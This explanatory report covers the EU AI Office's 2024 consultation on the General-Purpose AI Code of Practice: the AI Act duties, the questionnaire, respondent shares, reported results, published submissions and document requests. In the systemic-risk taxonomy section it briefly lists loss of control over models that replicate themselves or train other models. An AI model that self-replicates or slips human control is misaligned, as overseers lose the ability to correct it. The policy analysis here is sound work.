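# The AI Office's summary of the 2024 consultation on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

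## What the AI Office asked in summer 2024, and why

Between 30 July and 18 September 2024, the European AI Office held a public consultation on the rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their own products. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, wanted material for a Code of Practice that nobody had yet drafted. The Code is a voluntary document that providers (the companies and bodies that develop such models and place them on the EU market) can use to show that they comply with the law. The AI Office promised to publish a summary of the answers.

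The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024, two days after the consultation opened. Its rules for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce them: it can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

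### What the AI Act requires of providers

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) sets out the article's main duties. A provider must keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. It must give certain information to downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on someone else's model. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. It must also publish a summary of the content it used for training, using a template from the AI Office. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation and information duties if they make the model's parameters, architecture and usage information public and the model does not present a systemic risk.

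Article 55 imposes heavier duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. The Act defines this as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that can spread at scale along the value chain and either affects the EU market through the model's reach or threatens public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The law presumes such a risk once training uses more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A provider may try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Providers of these models must assess and mitigate systemic risks, evaluate the model and test it adversarially (by trying to make it fail or misbehave), protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack, and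 track and report serious incidents.

The AI Act doesn't specify how detailed a training summary must be or how much testing is enough. Under Article 56, codes of practice are meant to settle such questions, and the AI Office must "encourage and facilitate" them. A code should cover at least how to keep documentation current, how detailed the training-data summary should be, the type, nature and sources of systemic risks, and the measures for assessing and managing those risks. The deadline was 2 May 2025. If a code could not be finished by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission could set common rules instead.

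Signing a code has a modest legal effect. A signatory can use the code to demonstrate that it meets its obligations, but it does not get a presumption of conformity, under which authorities assume compliance unless there is evidence against it. That benefit goes to providers that follow a European harmonised standard, a technical norm set by the EU's standards bodies. A provider whose models carry no systemic risk can sign only the Article 53 part of the code. A provider that declines to sign has the same duties and must show by other adequate means that it fulfils them. The Commission assesses those means, according to the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*.

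Anyone who answered the consultation in August 2024 was commenting on a future Code that might have gained official standing across the Union. The original wording of Article 56(6), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allowed the Commission to approve a code by implementing act and give it "a general validity within the Union". The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removed that power in July 2026, on the ground that codes with so limited a legal effect did not need it.

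### Why the AI Office asked before there was a draft

The timetable explains a good deal. The Act left nine months between its entry into force and the deadline for the Code, and in that time the drafters had to write a first version and take it through three rounds of comment. In its background document for the consultation, the European AI Office's *Future-Proof AI Act*, the office gave the answers a definite job: they would "form the basis of the first drafting iteration". The drafters were to be independent experts, the Chairs, and the AI Office was still recruiting them while the consultation ran. (The press release of 30 July, the European Commission's *Commission launches consultation on the Code of Practice for general-purpose Artificial Intelligence* (2024), refers to the Commission's own upcoming draft. Under the call for participants, the Chairs write it.)

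The answers were also meant to help the AI Office develop the template for the training-data summary. The Act gave this task to the Office, and the Chairs had no power over it. Officials planned to develop the template in parallel with the Code and supply it early enough to serve as a minimum baseline, to which the Code could add detail. A rightsholder, meaning a person or organisation that owns or represents copyright in works that providers may use for training, could therefore influence both the template and the Code with one submission.

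Asking this early limited what the AI Office could learn, because respondents had no clauses to accept or reject. They ticked practices on lists that the AI Office had drawn up, and their choices show whether they favoured a type of measure but reveal little about how strict they thought it should be.

### The questionnaire

*Future-Proof AI Act* (2024) shows the full set of questions. It is the form completed on 16 September by COMMUNIA, a Brussels-based association for the public domain. The form had 28 questions in three parts. Fifteen offered options to tick, grade or rank, most of them with a box for comments. Nine were open questions, and four asked only for links to published material. Each text box held at most 700 characters, or roughly a hundred words.

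| Questions | Subject | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Documentation for downstream providers and for authorities | Options to tick, links |
| 5–6 | Copyright policy and rights reservations | Options to tick, comments |
| 7–9 | Training-data summary | Two with options and comments, one open |
| 10–11 | Systemic-risk taxonomy | Options to tick, room for additions |
| 12–17 | Risk assessment and model evaluation | Two graded lists, two open, two for links |
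| 18–21 | Technical risk mitigation | One graded list, two open, one for links |
| 22–25 | Internal risk management and governance | One graded list, two open, one for links |
| 26–28 | Reviewing and monitoring the Code | Two open, one ranking |

The first part dealt with transparency and copyright. Two annexes to the Act already list the minimum that providers must disclose, so the AI Office asked which items on those lists already had good practices and whether the lists should be longer. On copyright, respondents could select from seven possible elements of a provider's policy, ranging from naming someone responsible for it to preventing the model from generating infringing output. Rightsholders can also declare that nobody may copy their works for text and data mining. The AI Office asked which technologies could detect these rights reservations, often called opt-outs, at the level of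 a website, at the level of a single work, or through a service that collects them.

Question 7 is the one most directly tied to the template. The AI Office asked which categories of sources the training-data summary should present, and respondents could tick as many as they thought relevant:

- public or open data repositories
- content publicly available online, for example scraped from the internet
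- proprietary data that the provider generated itself
- user-generated data from the provider's own services or products
- copyright-protected content under licence from rightsholders
- other data from third parties, such as licensed databases or library collections
- synthetically generated data
- other
- I don't know

The AI Office left the harder issue, how much detail to give about each source, to the 700-character box below. Providers and rightsholders were most likely to disagree here, because a provider can agree to mention scraped data and still refuse to name the websites. Question 8 partly addressed this issue with nine further items, including the crawlers used, the share of each main source in the training data and the legal basis for using it. In question 9, which was open, the AI Office asked what providers should be allowed to withhold to protect trade secrets.

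The second and longest part concerned models with systemic risk. It began with the taxonomy, the list and classification of risks that providers would have to assess. Question 10 set out a proposed list, which the AI Office had based on a recital of the Act and on international approaches:

- **From model malfunctions:** harmful bias and discrimination; misinformation and harm to privacy; major accidents; loss of control, for instance over models that replicate themselves or train other models.
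- **From malicious use:** disinformation; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; offensive cyber capabilities.
- **Other systemic risks:** any other foreseeable damage to fundamental rights, democratic processes, public health and safety, security (including economic security) or society as a whole.

Respondents could call the list comprehensive, call for "further or more specific" risks, or tick "I don't know". They had no way to say that the list was too long. The second answer also combined two views, because respondents who wanted a new risk added and those who only wanted an existing entry divided more finely would both have chosen it. Any percentage for this question therefore does not show how many respondents held each of these views. Question 11 then offered eight possible sources of systemic risk, including a model's autonomy, its access to tools, how a provider releases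 it and the amount of computation behind it.

The rest of the second part centred on four lists, with 51 measures in total. For each measure, respondents stated how far they agreed that providers should take it. Nine measures concerned risk assessment (such as risk thresholds, forecasts of a model's capabilities and third-party involvement), eleven concerned the evaluation of models, and eleven concerned technical mitigation, such as filters or techniques for removing a harmful capability from a model. The longest list, on governance, had twenty measures, ranging from whistleblower protection to know-your-customer checks. The scale leaned towards approval because it had two options for agreement, "strongly agree" and "somewhat agree", but only one for disagreement, "disagree". Some entries were very broad. Third-party involvement could refer to inspections of training data, of models or of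 a company's internal governance, and respondents who strongly agreed did not have to specify which.

The AI Office also asked open questions alongside these lists. It asked three times what providers would find hardest, once each for assessment, mitigation and governance. It asked four times, including once in the last part, how the Code could reflect differences in size and capacity between providers, giving small firms and start-ups as the example.

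In the short last part, respondents could suggest indicators for measuring whether signatories kept their commitments. They also ranked the factors that should decide when to revise the Code: fixed intervals, alerts from independent experts and other stakeholders, or continuous monitoring of technology and markets. At the end they could upload one document. The AI Office also welcomed partial replies, so the number of answers could vary widely between questions. COMMUNIA, for example, commented only on copyright and training data.

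### Timetable, participants and the separate call

The AI Office first set a deadline of 10 September, which gave respondents six weeks over the summer break. On 8 August, eleven industry associations asked for at least two more weeks, in CCIA's *Joint Industry Request To Extend Deadline For Trustworthy General-Purpose AI Consultation* (2024). They argued that a trade association cannot state a position before collecting its members' views. The AI Office later extended the deadline by eight days, to 18 September. The letter may have influenced this decision, but the AI Office's notice on the form gives no reason for the extension.

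The AI Office opened the consultation, in English only, to anyone with relevant expertise or a perspective to offer. It named model providers, downstream providers, other industry, civil society, rightsholders, academics, independent experts and public authorities, and respondents chose one of these categories or "others".

On the same day, 30 July, the AI Office launched a separate call for people to join the Plenary, the body that would discuss the drafts. Accounts of the Code often confuse the call with the consultation. The call closed earlier than the consultation, on 25 August, and not everyone was eligible. Organisations had to be listed in the EU's Transparency Register. Companies had to show existing or planned operations in the Union, while civil society and rightsholder organisations had to be present there and represent a wider group. Academics and independent experts could come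 from anywhere if they proved their expertise. Individual rightsholders could answer the consultation, but the AI Office encouraged those who wanted a place in the Plenary to work through an organisation that represented them. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that nearly 1,000 participants joined through the call. The consultation received fewer than half as many responses.

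The Plenary had four working groups: transparency and copyright, risk identification and assessment, risk mitigation, and internal risk management and governance. The questionnaire was divided the same way so that answers could go straight to the relevant group. Each group had a Chair and, where needed, vice-chairs, all unpaid and without financial interests that could affect their independence. They would write a first draft from the consultation answers and revise it after each round of comments from the Plenary. Because the Code was mainly addressed to model providers, they also had separate workshops with the Chairs, and the AI Office promised to share the minutes with the whole Plenary.

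### What the AI Office promised to publish

The AI Office promised in both the background document and the form that it "will publish a summary of the results of the consultation". The results would be based on aggregated data and the AI Office would not quote respondents directly, so readers would be unable to tell which company or association had argued what.

The AI Office said that all contributions "may be made publicly available" and warned respondents to leave out confidential information. Organisations could ask it to withhold the name of the person who filled in the form, but not their own name or size; individuals could request full anonymity. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *EU AI Office Seeks Stakeholder Engagement in Drafting AI Act Implementing Rules*, told readers that contributions "will be made public" on the Commission's website, although the AI Office had not committed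 to publishing them. The AI Office also set no date for the summary.

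## The results reported in autumn 2024

On 30 September 2024, twelve days after the consultation closed, the AI Office presented the consultation's initial results at the online meeting that opened the Plenary. The presentation came "ahead of their publication in autumn", according to the European Commission's press release of that day, *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took place* (2024). Bertuzzi (2024), in *Leaders on EU's AI code of practice named as work kicks off*, reported for the news service MLex that attendees saw "some of the initial results".

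It is unclear whether the AI Office later published the full summary. On 29 March 2025 the European Commission's web page on the Code linked to the notice that had launched the consultation, but not to any results. The account below therefore relies on the initial results as recorded by the press and by the executive director of CEPIC, a picture industry association, who attended the meeting. CEPIC (2024) published a record of the meeting three days later. All the percentages for this consultation come from CEPIC, as the Commission's announcements give only the total number of submissions.

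CEPIC's record contains some mistakes. CEPIC thought its answer to the consultation had earned it an invitation to the Plenary, but only those who had signed up through the separate call could attend. It also mentioned "over 1,000 written submissions", a number that fits the call, not the consultation. Its total of 427 respondents, however, matches the one the Chairs gave five months later in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). CEPIC's numbers are probably correct, but its descriptions of what they measure need checking.

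### Who answered

CEPIC gives the shares of four groups, which together make up 86% of the 427 respondents. The head counts below are calculated from those shares, which CEPIC rounded to whole percentages, so the count for each named group could be off by about two.

| Group | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 32% | 137 |
| Rightsholders | 25% | 107 |
| Civil society | 16% | 68 |
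| Academia | 13% | 56 |
| Not named by CEPIC | 14% | 60 |

The form had eight categories, three of them for business: model providers, downstream providers and other industry. Two later requests for access to the submissions help narrow down the missing 14%. Gorwa, in *Consultation on 'Trustworthy General-Purpose AI'*, referred to 22 documents from model providers. Veale, in *All responses to the consultation on Trustworthy General-Purpose AI*, cited 11 from public authorities and about 60 from other industry organisations.

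If CEPIC's "industry" covers all three business categories, about 55 respondents were downstream providers, and the 60 whose categories CEPIC doesn't name were the public authorities plus about 49 people or bodies that ticked "others". CEPIC's wording also fits a second reading, in which the AI Office showed model providers separately. In that case, model providers are among the 60, and only about 27 respondents ticked "others". On both readings, the companies that would have to follow the Code made up only around 5% of respondents.

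CEPIC also reports that about 250 organisations, or 59% of all respondents, were based in the EU. At least half of the respondents represented "startups and organisations with fewer than 49 employees". The form had size bands but no box for start-ups, and the band for small organisations, which ended at 49 employees, included charities and trade associations as well as companies. Industry as a whole supplied only about 137 answers, so dozens of the small organisations cannot have been companies.

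Other Commission texts give slightly different totals. The European Commission's *Industry, academia and civil society contribute to the work* (2024), published six days after the deadline, gives "almost 430 submissions", which is consistent with 427. Officials used the same figure again on the day of the Plenary. Two texts about the template for the training-data summary give higher totals. The European Commission's web page of March 2025 has "more than 430" responses, and its *General FAQ* has "over 430". The Commission does not explain the difference. A later count does not obviously explain it, because the Chairs still wrote 427 in March 2025. Officials may have added answers that arrived outside the online form, or rounded up. A handful of extra responses would shift the shares by about one percentage point at most.

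### What respondents favoured

The initial results covered only the closed questions. Twelve days would have been very little time to read several hundred sets of comments. CEPIC reports results for at most five of the form's fifteen closed questions. Those results concern documentation, training data, technical mitigation and governance.

**Documentation.** CEPIC writes that about 50% of all respondents supported three "measures": defining a model's intended tasks and the systems it can go into, clear licensing of the model, and specifying the type and format of its inputs and outputs. All three appear in the lists of documentation items on the form, which Communia's *Multi-stakeholder Consultation Future-Proof AI Act* (2024) reproduces. But the AI Office had asked which of these items already had adequate practices, not whether respondents supported them.

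On the form's wording, the figure means that half the respondents thought someone in the industry was already documenting these basic facts well, whereas CEPIC's wording would mean that only half wanted providers to disclose them. The three items scored higher than all the others, which included the origin of the training data, the computing power used and the model's energy consumption. Respondents who skipped the question or ticked "I don't know" would have lowered the percentages, so the other half did not necessarily think that current practice was poor.

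**Training data.** CEPIC's next list has the highest figures in the first part of the consultation, with 70% to 80% support and "very large agreement across stakeholders". The three entries are the "use of publicly available content scraped from the internet", the use of copyright-protected content under licence, and data from public or open repositories. Taken literally, these figures would mean that at least 70% of respondents, a quarter of them rightsholders, approved of scraping.

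The entries match almost word for word three of the options in question 7, which is about the sources that the training-data summary should present. Between 70% and 80% of respondents wanted providers to disclose that they had used such material. Press accounts of the meeting also describe these categories as sources to disclose.

Rightsholders had an interest in ticking every box, but they alone cannot account for the result. If all 107 of them ticked scraped content and every respondent answered the question, between 60% and 73% of the other respondents must also have ticked it to bring the total to 70% to 80%. The result is good evidence of broad support for naming these categories, but it doesn't show how much detail respondents wanted on each. CEPIC gives no figures for the four other kinds of source on the form.

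**Technical risk mitigation.** The highest figures of all, at 90%, are for data governance and for designing models to be trustworthy, such as by making them reliable, fair and secure. These were among the least demanding measures. The form's examples of data governance were "data selection, cleaning, quality control", which any competent developer does for commercial reasons. CEPIC does not say whether the 90% combines "strongly agree" and "somewhat agree", but it probably does.

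CEPIC also lists fine-tuning, unlearning, guardrails at deployment, regular updates and performance checks, and action against misuse as priorities, but gives no percentages for them. It describes unlearning as a way to remove "problematic data", which rightsholders could misread as support for deleting their works from trained models. The example on the form was the removal of "specific harmful capabilities". CEPIC's list omits three of the eleven measures: labelling AI-generated content, controls on access to tools and autonomy, and mitigations built into a model's architecture or components. These may have had less support, or CEPIC may have left them out for brevity.

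**Governance.** CEPIC reports broad agreement, again without percentages, on five of the twenty governance measures:

- traceability of datasets, processes and decisions
- a risk management framework for the whole life of a model
- transparency reports, such as model cards
- human oversight
- internal resources for assessing and mitigating risk

A provider can carry out all five with its own staff. CEPIC does not list measures that would involve outsiders or give them power over the company, such as external audits, access for researchers and whistleblower protection.

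Neither CEPIC nor the press accounts of the meeting report any results on the systemic-risk taxonomy, the elements of a copyright policy, the technologies for detecting rights reservations, or the twenty measures on risk assessment and model evaluation.

### Where providers and others disagreed

CEPIC's record gives an impression of harmony, but the news site Euractiv opened its report on the meeting with the conflict. The Portuguese consumer-law association apDC reposted the report's opening paragraphs. According to apDC's *Commission discloses disagreements between general-purpose AI providers and other stakeholders* (2024), the Commission itself disclosed the differences, so officials must have sorted at least some of the answers by type of respondent.

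The details of the dispute come from a second-hand account, *EU GPAI Code of Practice drafting sparks disagreements*, by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy. Respondents other than providers supported disclosing data sources such as licensed content and scraped data, while providers were "less inclined to share information about open datasets". Opinions also differed on "strict risk measures like third-party audits".

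Providers may have been reluctant to disclose open datasets precisely because anyone can download them. Once a provider names an open dataset, a rightsholder can search it for their own works, which isn't possible if the provider says only that a model learned from web pages. However, CADE does not give the providers' reasons, and its one sentence on the matter may simplify a more complicated result. If that sentence is accurate, providers and others disagreed even about which categories belonged in the training-data summary, before considering how detailed it should be.

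CADE's account does not specify what providers objected to about audits. The AI Office had asked separately about third parties in risk assessment, independent evaluators of models, and external accountability measures such as audits. A company might welcome outside experts who test a finished model but refuse to let auditors inspect its internal decisions. CADE also gives no percentages, so the gap between providers and other respondents could be anything from moderate to nearly total.

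### How a high total can hide an objection

CEPIC's "very large agreement" and CADE's disagreement over the same data sources can both be right, because so few respondents were providers. If the 22 provider documents in Gorwa's request came from 22 respondents, and all 22 opposed a measure that the other 405 respondents backed, overall support would be 405 out of 427, or about 95%. A reader who saw only the total would think the measure had broad support, including from the companies that had to carry it out, when all of them had opposed it.

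The same arithmetic gives the lowest possible support within each group at the levels that CEPIC reports:

| Overall support | Respondents not in favour | Fewest in favour among 22 providers | Among 137 from industry | Among 107 rightsholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43 | 0 | 94 (69%) | 64 (60%) |
| 80% | 85 | 0 | 52 (38%) | 22 (21%) |
| 70% | 128 | 0 | 9 (7%) | 0 |
| 50% | 213 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

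So the totals give some information about the large groups. If 90% of all respondents agreed on data governance, at least two thirds of industry must have agreed. But even a 90% total is compatible with anything from unanimous support to unanimous opposition among the model providers.

These minimums hold only if everyone answered the question, and many rightsholders may have skipped the pages on systemic risk. If only 250 respondents graded data governance, 90% of them would be 225, or 53% of all who took part. CEPIC does not give the number of answers for any question. The number of providers is also uncertain, because the category on the form included those "acting on behalf of" providers, and the 22 documents may not have come from 22 separate companies.

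### The report on a comparable consultation

The AI Office has published a much fuller analysis of another AI Act consultation, on the definition of an AI system and on prohibited practices. It commissioned the analysis from the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank. Malta's data protection authority (IDPC) describes the result in *European Commission releases analysis of stakeholder feedback on AI definitions* (2025). The analysts went through the responses to each of 88 questions, in nine sections. This consultation drew a similar number of replies, nearly 400, but its questionnaire was about three times as long as the one on general-purpose models.

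Industry sent 47.2% of those replies, compared with the 32% that CEPIC recorded for the Code. Citizens sent 5.74%, or about 23 replies. CEPIC has no equivalent figure for individuals, although the form for the Code separated people who answered in a personal capacity from organisations. The think tank also reported that respondents asked for clearer definitions of terms such as "adaptiveness" and "autonomy" because they feared that the Act would otherwise cover conventional software by accident.

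That report came out in May 2025, more than three months after the rules had begun to apply, so it was of little use to anyone who wanted to influence the Commission's first guidelines on them. Timing mattered even more for the Code. The Commission released the first draft in November 2024 and described it as "based on the contributions" to the consultation. To check that description, members of the Plenary needed to know, while the draft was still open to comment, what each group of respondents had asked for.

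## What the individual responses add

CEPIC gives percentages but not the reasons behind them. To learn why a group wanted something, readers have to see its submission, and the AI Office had said only that it might publish the submissions. Some respondents put theirs online, and researchers asked the Commission for the rest.

At least ten organisations published their responses. COMMUNIA (2024) posted its completed form with a short commentary. The Society of Audiovisual Authors (SAA), whose 34 member organisations manage rights for screenwriters and directors, and Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital-rights organisation, posted their completed forms without commentary. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and develops open models, lists a questionnaire response and a free-text submission among its policy papers. The US Chamber of Commerce released its response, *FINAL USCC EU GPAI COP Comments*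 (Chorlins, 2024), the day after the deadline. The other five organisations are think tanks, advocacy groups and a trade association.

These ten respondents are not a representative sample of the 427. They chose to publish their submissions, nearly all work on public policy professionally, and none is an individual, a university or a public authority. The submissions are useful for their arguments but can't be used to estimate how many respondents agreed.

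### Three requests to the Commission

On 7 January 2025, Michael Veale, who studies technology law at University College London, asked the Commission for every response to the consultation. EU law gives the Commission 15 working days to answer such a request and lets it take another 15. Veale expected no difficulty, because the consultation form had warned respondents that their answers might become public. The Commission first asked for his postal address. Veale pointed out that the European Ombudsman had once found this requirement to be maladministration. When he gave an address in London, officials replied that under rules in force since December 2024 they no longer accepted requests from non-EU citizens. The published correspondence does not show how they resolved this, but they went on to handle the request.

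Veale then narrowed it to 15 documents: the 11 submissions from public authorities, one additional document from a model provider, and the responses of the trade association DIGITALEUROPE and the think tanks Bruegel and Center for Data Innovation. The Commission sent 16 files. Veale complained that it had left out the documents respondents had uploaded with their forms, and listed eight submissions with missing uploads. He wrote that in many cases the upload was the entire substance of the response.

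The Center for Data Innovation's *Submission to the Multi-stakeholder Consultation ‘Future-Proof AI Act’* (2024), which the Center published itself, sets out six recommendations over several pages, far more text than the boxes on the form could hold. It is organized around the four working groups, as was the AI Office's template for uploads.

In September 2025 Veale applied for a formal review. The Commission extended its deadline to 28 October because it had not gathered "all the elements necessary", then missed the new deadline. In November the department responsible registered his January request again as a new case, which Veale thought was a mistake. It extended the deadline for that case too, saying it had to consult other services, and on 22 December it wrote that it could not reply in time.

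Robert Gorwa, of the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, had filed nearly the same request one day after Veale. The Commission gave the same reason for extending the deadline, and missed the new one in February 2025. Gorwa offered to limit his request to the 22 documents from model providers, which officials had already identified. He also argued that officials did not need to consult the companies first, because every respondent had accepted possible publication. That is a fair point about the substance of the submissions, but officials still had to remove the names of people who had asked for anonymity. After two reminders he received 5 files, and later another 14. The number of files does not show whether he received all 22 submissions, since a file may be a covering letter or contain several responses.

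Mateus Carvalho, who was studying how civil-society groups took part in the drafting, asked for lists of participants, meeting records and details of the contractors' work in a request of 5 December 2025, published on the website AsktheEU. From the consultation he wanted only the submissions on systemic risk. On 10 February 2026, after missing an extended deadline, the Commission proposed a limit of 15 documents. Carvalho accepted that officials had to contain their workload but replied that no EU legislation or case law set such a limit, and that 15 documents were too few for research. He restated his request by category, and officials sent batches of 6, 2 and 9 files. At 15 documents per request, a researcher would need 29 requests to obtain all 427 submissions.

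### What a count of ticks leaves out

In its *Response to the European AI Office’s Multi-stakeholder Consultation on Trustworthy General-Purpose AI* (2024), the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank on data policy, ticked only "Other" in question 11, on the sources of systemic risk. It commented that all eight sources on the AI Office's list could create systemic risk, but not in every case. A count of ticks would leave out this comment, so CIPL would appear to reject all eight.

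CIPL left the graded tables blank because it did not know how to interpret options such as "somewhat agree" without context. It did write that providers should adopt "strong data governance", one of the two measures that reached 90% in CEPIC's record, but its support could not have been counted in that figure.

Counting responses can also mean counting the same argument twice. Homo Digitalis answered the question on opt-out technology in almost the same words that COMMUNIA had submitted two days earlier. Organisations often share drafts, and there is nothing improper in that, but a tally of such answers reflects coordination as well as opinion.

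### How detailed the training-data summary should be

SAA wanted each provider's summary of its training content to list the websites it had scraped, the rightsholders that had licensed works to it and the third parties that had supplied other content. It argued that the Act requires the summary in order to help people with legitimate interests enforce their rights. A film director who reads only that a model was trained on "publicly available web data" does not have enough information to do that. SAA suggested that collecting societies, which license works for many authors at once and distribute the royalties, receive further detail in confidence during licensing talks, because they need to know which works a provider used.

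COMMUNIA usually argues for freer use of works, but it also asked for a list of the main datasets and, for scraped material, a "weighted list of the top domains". This is less than SAA requested, because a small website might not be among the top domains. COMMUNIA cited privacy, research and freedom of expression as well as copyright, and it held that trade secrets should not prevent any of this disclosure.

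The Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) was a little more flexible. It accepted that providers could summarise some datasets or remove some information, as long as exceptions were few and authorities and courts could review them. It also wanted providers to disclose both that they had used a work and how they had used it.

On the other side, the Center for Data Innovation argued that disclosure should depend on the audience. It said that a company building on a model needs to know about its training, test results and limits, but that most of the public could not interpret such material, and publishing it could expose trade secrets and reveal capabilities that people might misuse. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) has nearly 400 member companies, including AI developers, so its views are probably close to those of providers. SIIA's *Multi-stakeholder Consultation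 on Trustworthy General Purpose AI* (2024) recommends basing the Code's transparency rules on model cards, the fact sheets that many developers already publish with their models. SIIA wanted the AI Office to view any requirement beyond current practice "with caution".

The Center's objection is strongest against publishing the training data itself, which neither SAA nor COMMUNIA had requested. It is weaker against a list of websites, because the Act requires a public summary and a rightsholder needs no technical training to look for a familiar address. The remaining concern is trade secrets, but neither the Center nor SIIA explained what a competitor would gain from the list. One plausible answer is that the mix of sources helps make one model better than another. If so, COMMUNIA's shorter list would reveal more to competitors than SAA's longer one, because it would include the weight given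 to each source.

### How providers should honour rights reservations

COMMUNIA accepted that EU copyright law permits text and data mining unless the rightsholder has opted out, and suggested how to make this system workable. It argued that providers should recognise signals on websites, such as robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages to leave alone. Only the person who controls the site can set such a signal, and that is often not the author, so COMMUNIA argued that providers should also recognise signals attached to the work itself, which stay with the file wherever it is hosted. It wanted a small number of standard signals, a public register of opt-outs, and a vocabulary precise enough for an author to refuse generative AI but allow other uses.

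COMMUNIA also proposed a limit on opt-outs that would help providers. An opt-out would keep a work out of new models, but a provider would not have to remove the work from a model it had already trained. COMMUNIA considered such removal technically impossible at the time. Providers would announce a cut-off date for each model.

SAA considered the opt-out unsuitable for individual authors. A screenwriter has usually licensed a film to several companies, which show it on many platforms, so the screenwriter cannot attach an opt-out signal to every copy. SAA knew of no convenient technology for doing this. It wanted providers to take licences from collecting societies, which would then handle opt-outs with their own members, and to face liability if they refused a licence on fair terms. Several societies had already reserved their members' rights. SAA complained that international AI companies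 did not seem interested in negotiating, even when societies wrote to them.

SAA also disputed that the exception for text and data mining covers generative AI. It cited a study, published that month, in which Tim Dornis and Sebastian Stober argued that mining extracts only a text's meaning, while generative models also absorb its expression. If they are right, providers need licences even for works whose owners have not reserved their rights. A voluntary Code could not settle this, because interpreting the copyright directive is up to the courts.

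The Center for Data Innovation wanted the Code to explain how to comply with the existing exception without adding new burdens. It opposed mandatory technologies and preferred "current best practices", which could change as tools improved. This flexibility disadvantages rightsholders, because without a short list of recognised signals to choose from, an author may not discover that a provider ignores their signal until a crawler has copied the work. Liberties, like COMMUNIA, favoured machine-readable standards. It added that rightsholders need to know what providers have used before they can make an informed choice about opting out, so a vague training-data summary would also weaken the opt-out.

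SIIA expressly left copyright aside.

### Which risks belong in the taxonomy

SAA, like COMMUNIA, did not comment on systemic risk. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation for responsible AI, makes the fullest argument for a wider view of this risk in a paper it uploaded with its answers. *Trustworthiness of GPAI* (2024) starts from the Act's assumption that systemic risk grows with a model's capabilities and reach. ALLAI uses "capability" to mean how well a model performs particular tasks, and "generality" to mean how far that performance extends across different tasks and environments, including ones the developer never considered.

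ALLAI argued that a very general model is more likely to show emergent capabilities, which nobody trained it to have and which can appear suddenly. Tests based on what a model has already demonstrated would miss them. ALLAI added that fine-tuning (further training to adjust a model's behaviour) controls such a model less reliably, because no training set covers every situation. It therefore asked the AI Office to include generality in the criteria for systemic risk and to count the potential for emergent capabilities as a source of that risk.

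The Center for Data Innovation wanted nearly the reverse, with providers' duties dealing mainly with risks that people have already observed and researchers studying the speculative ones. The practical argument for this is that a company has limited money and staff for safety and should spend them first on documented threats. But the Act's definition of systemic risk covers "reasonably foreseeable" effects as well as actual ones, so a Code that left the foreseeable ones to researchers would be narrower than the law. The weakness of ALLAI's proposal is that nobody can tell whether a provider has properly assessed a model's potential for abilities it has not yet shown unless someone can measure that potential.

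SIIA preferred that the Code focus on risks governments already agreed on, and pointed to the US standards agency NIST, the G7's code of conduct and the national AI safety institutes. Companies that operate in several countries would then have one set of tests to run. SIIA also asked the Code to consider marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds compared with the next best alternative. If a search engine already provides the same dangerous instructions, the model adds little risk. But if the alternative is last year's model, each release can look harmless while the total risk grows.

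CIPL objected to categories as broad as "safety" or "society as a whole" and asked the AI Office to name actual harms, such as harassment or extremism. Homo Digitalis also wanted more precision, but it wanted to widen the taxonomy to cover all fundamental rights, where the draft list singled out privacy and non-discrimination. It also asked to replace "harm" with "infringement", because EU courts can find a violation of rights without proof of harm. People affected by a model rarely have the documents or expertise to prove that its design harmed them.

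Liberties was worried that a few companies control access to the most powerful models and the economic benefits, and also decide which values to build in. It feared that this could deepen inequality between countries and leave models unable to reflect diverse social views. No test of a single model would detect such a risk. It would have to go under "society as a whole", the heading that CIPL found too broad.

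### Whether outside assessors should check providers

The submissions give some of the reasons behind the reported dispute over third-party audits. Homo Digitalis wanted independent assessors to help decide which risks are unacceptable and wanted providers to publish the results. It also proposed regular independent audits of copyright compliance. Its comment on assessors is brief, but its remarks about harm support using them, because if outsiders cannot see a company's documents, someone independent needs access to them.

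CIPL thought the decision to use or require third parties should depend on the context and the model's potential for risk, not on a general rule. It asked the Commission for guidance on "voluntary" outside assessments. It also noted that providers of open-source models may be less able to monitor risks after release than providers of closed models. It listed an ethics council to oversee evaluations among the practices that developers could adopt where feasible.

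Two of SIIA's points bear on outside assessors, though it did not discuss such assessors directly. It wrote that measurement science "remains in its infancy" for advanced models, which means auditors have few agreed standards to apply. It also trusted providers' own expertise and commercial incentives, since customers are more likely to adopt models from companies with good practices.

The lack of standards limits what an audit can prove, but it limits providers' own tests too, so it isn't a good reason to rely on providers alone. CIPL's position is also compatible with compulsory checks on the riskiest models. Its main disagreement with Homo Digitalis may be over who decides which models are risky enough to need them.

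## From the results to the final Code

The AI Office had promised to base the first draft on the consultation answers, and its publications show that the Chairs could draw on them from the start. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers in Code of Practice drafting* (2024) announced a meeting on 23 October 2024 at which the Chairs would ask providers guiding questions, "for instance based on the providers' recent consultation submissions". Providers could therefore explain their answers in person before the first draft came out. The working groups, which included the other participants, began discussing the draft on 18 November, four days after its publication.

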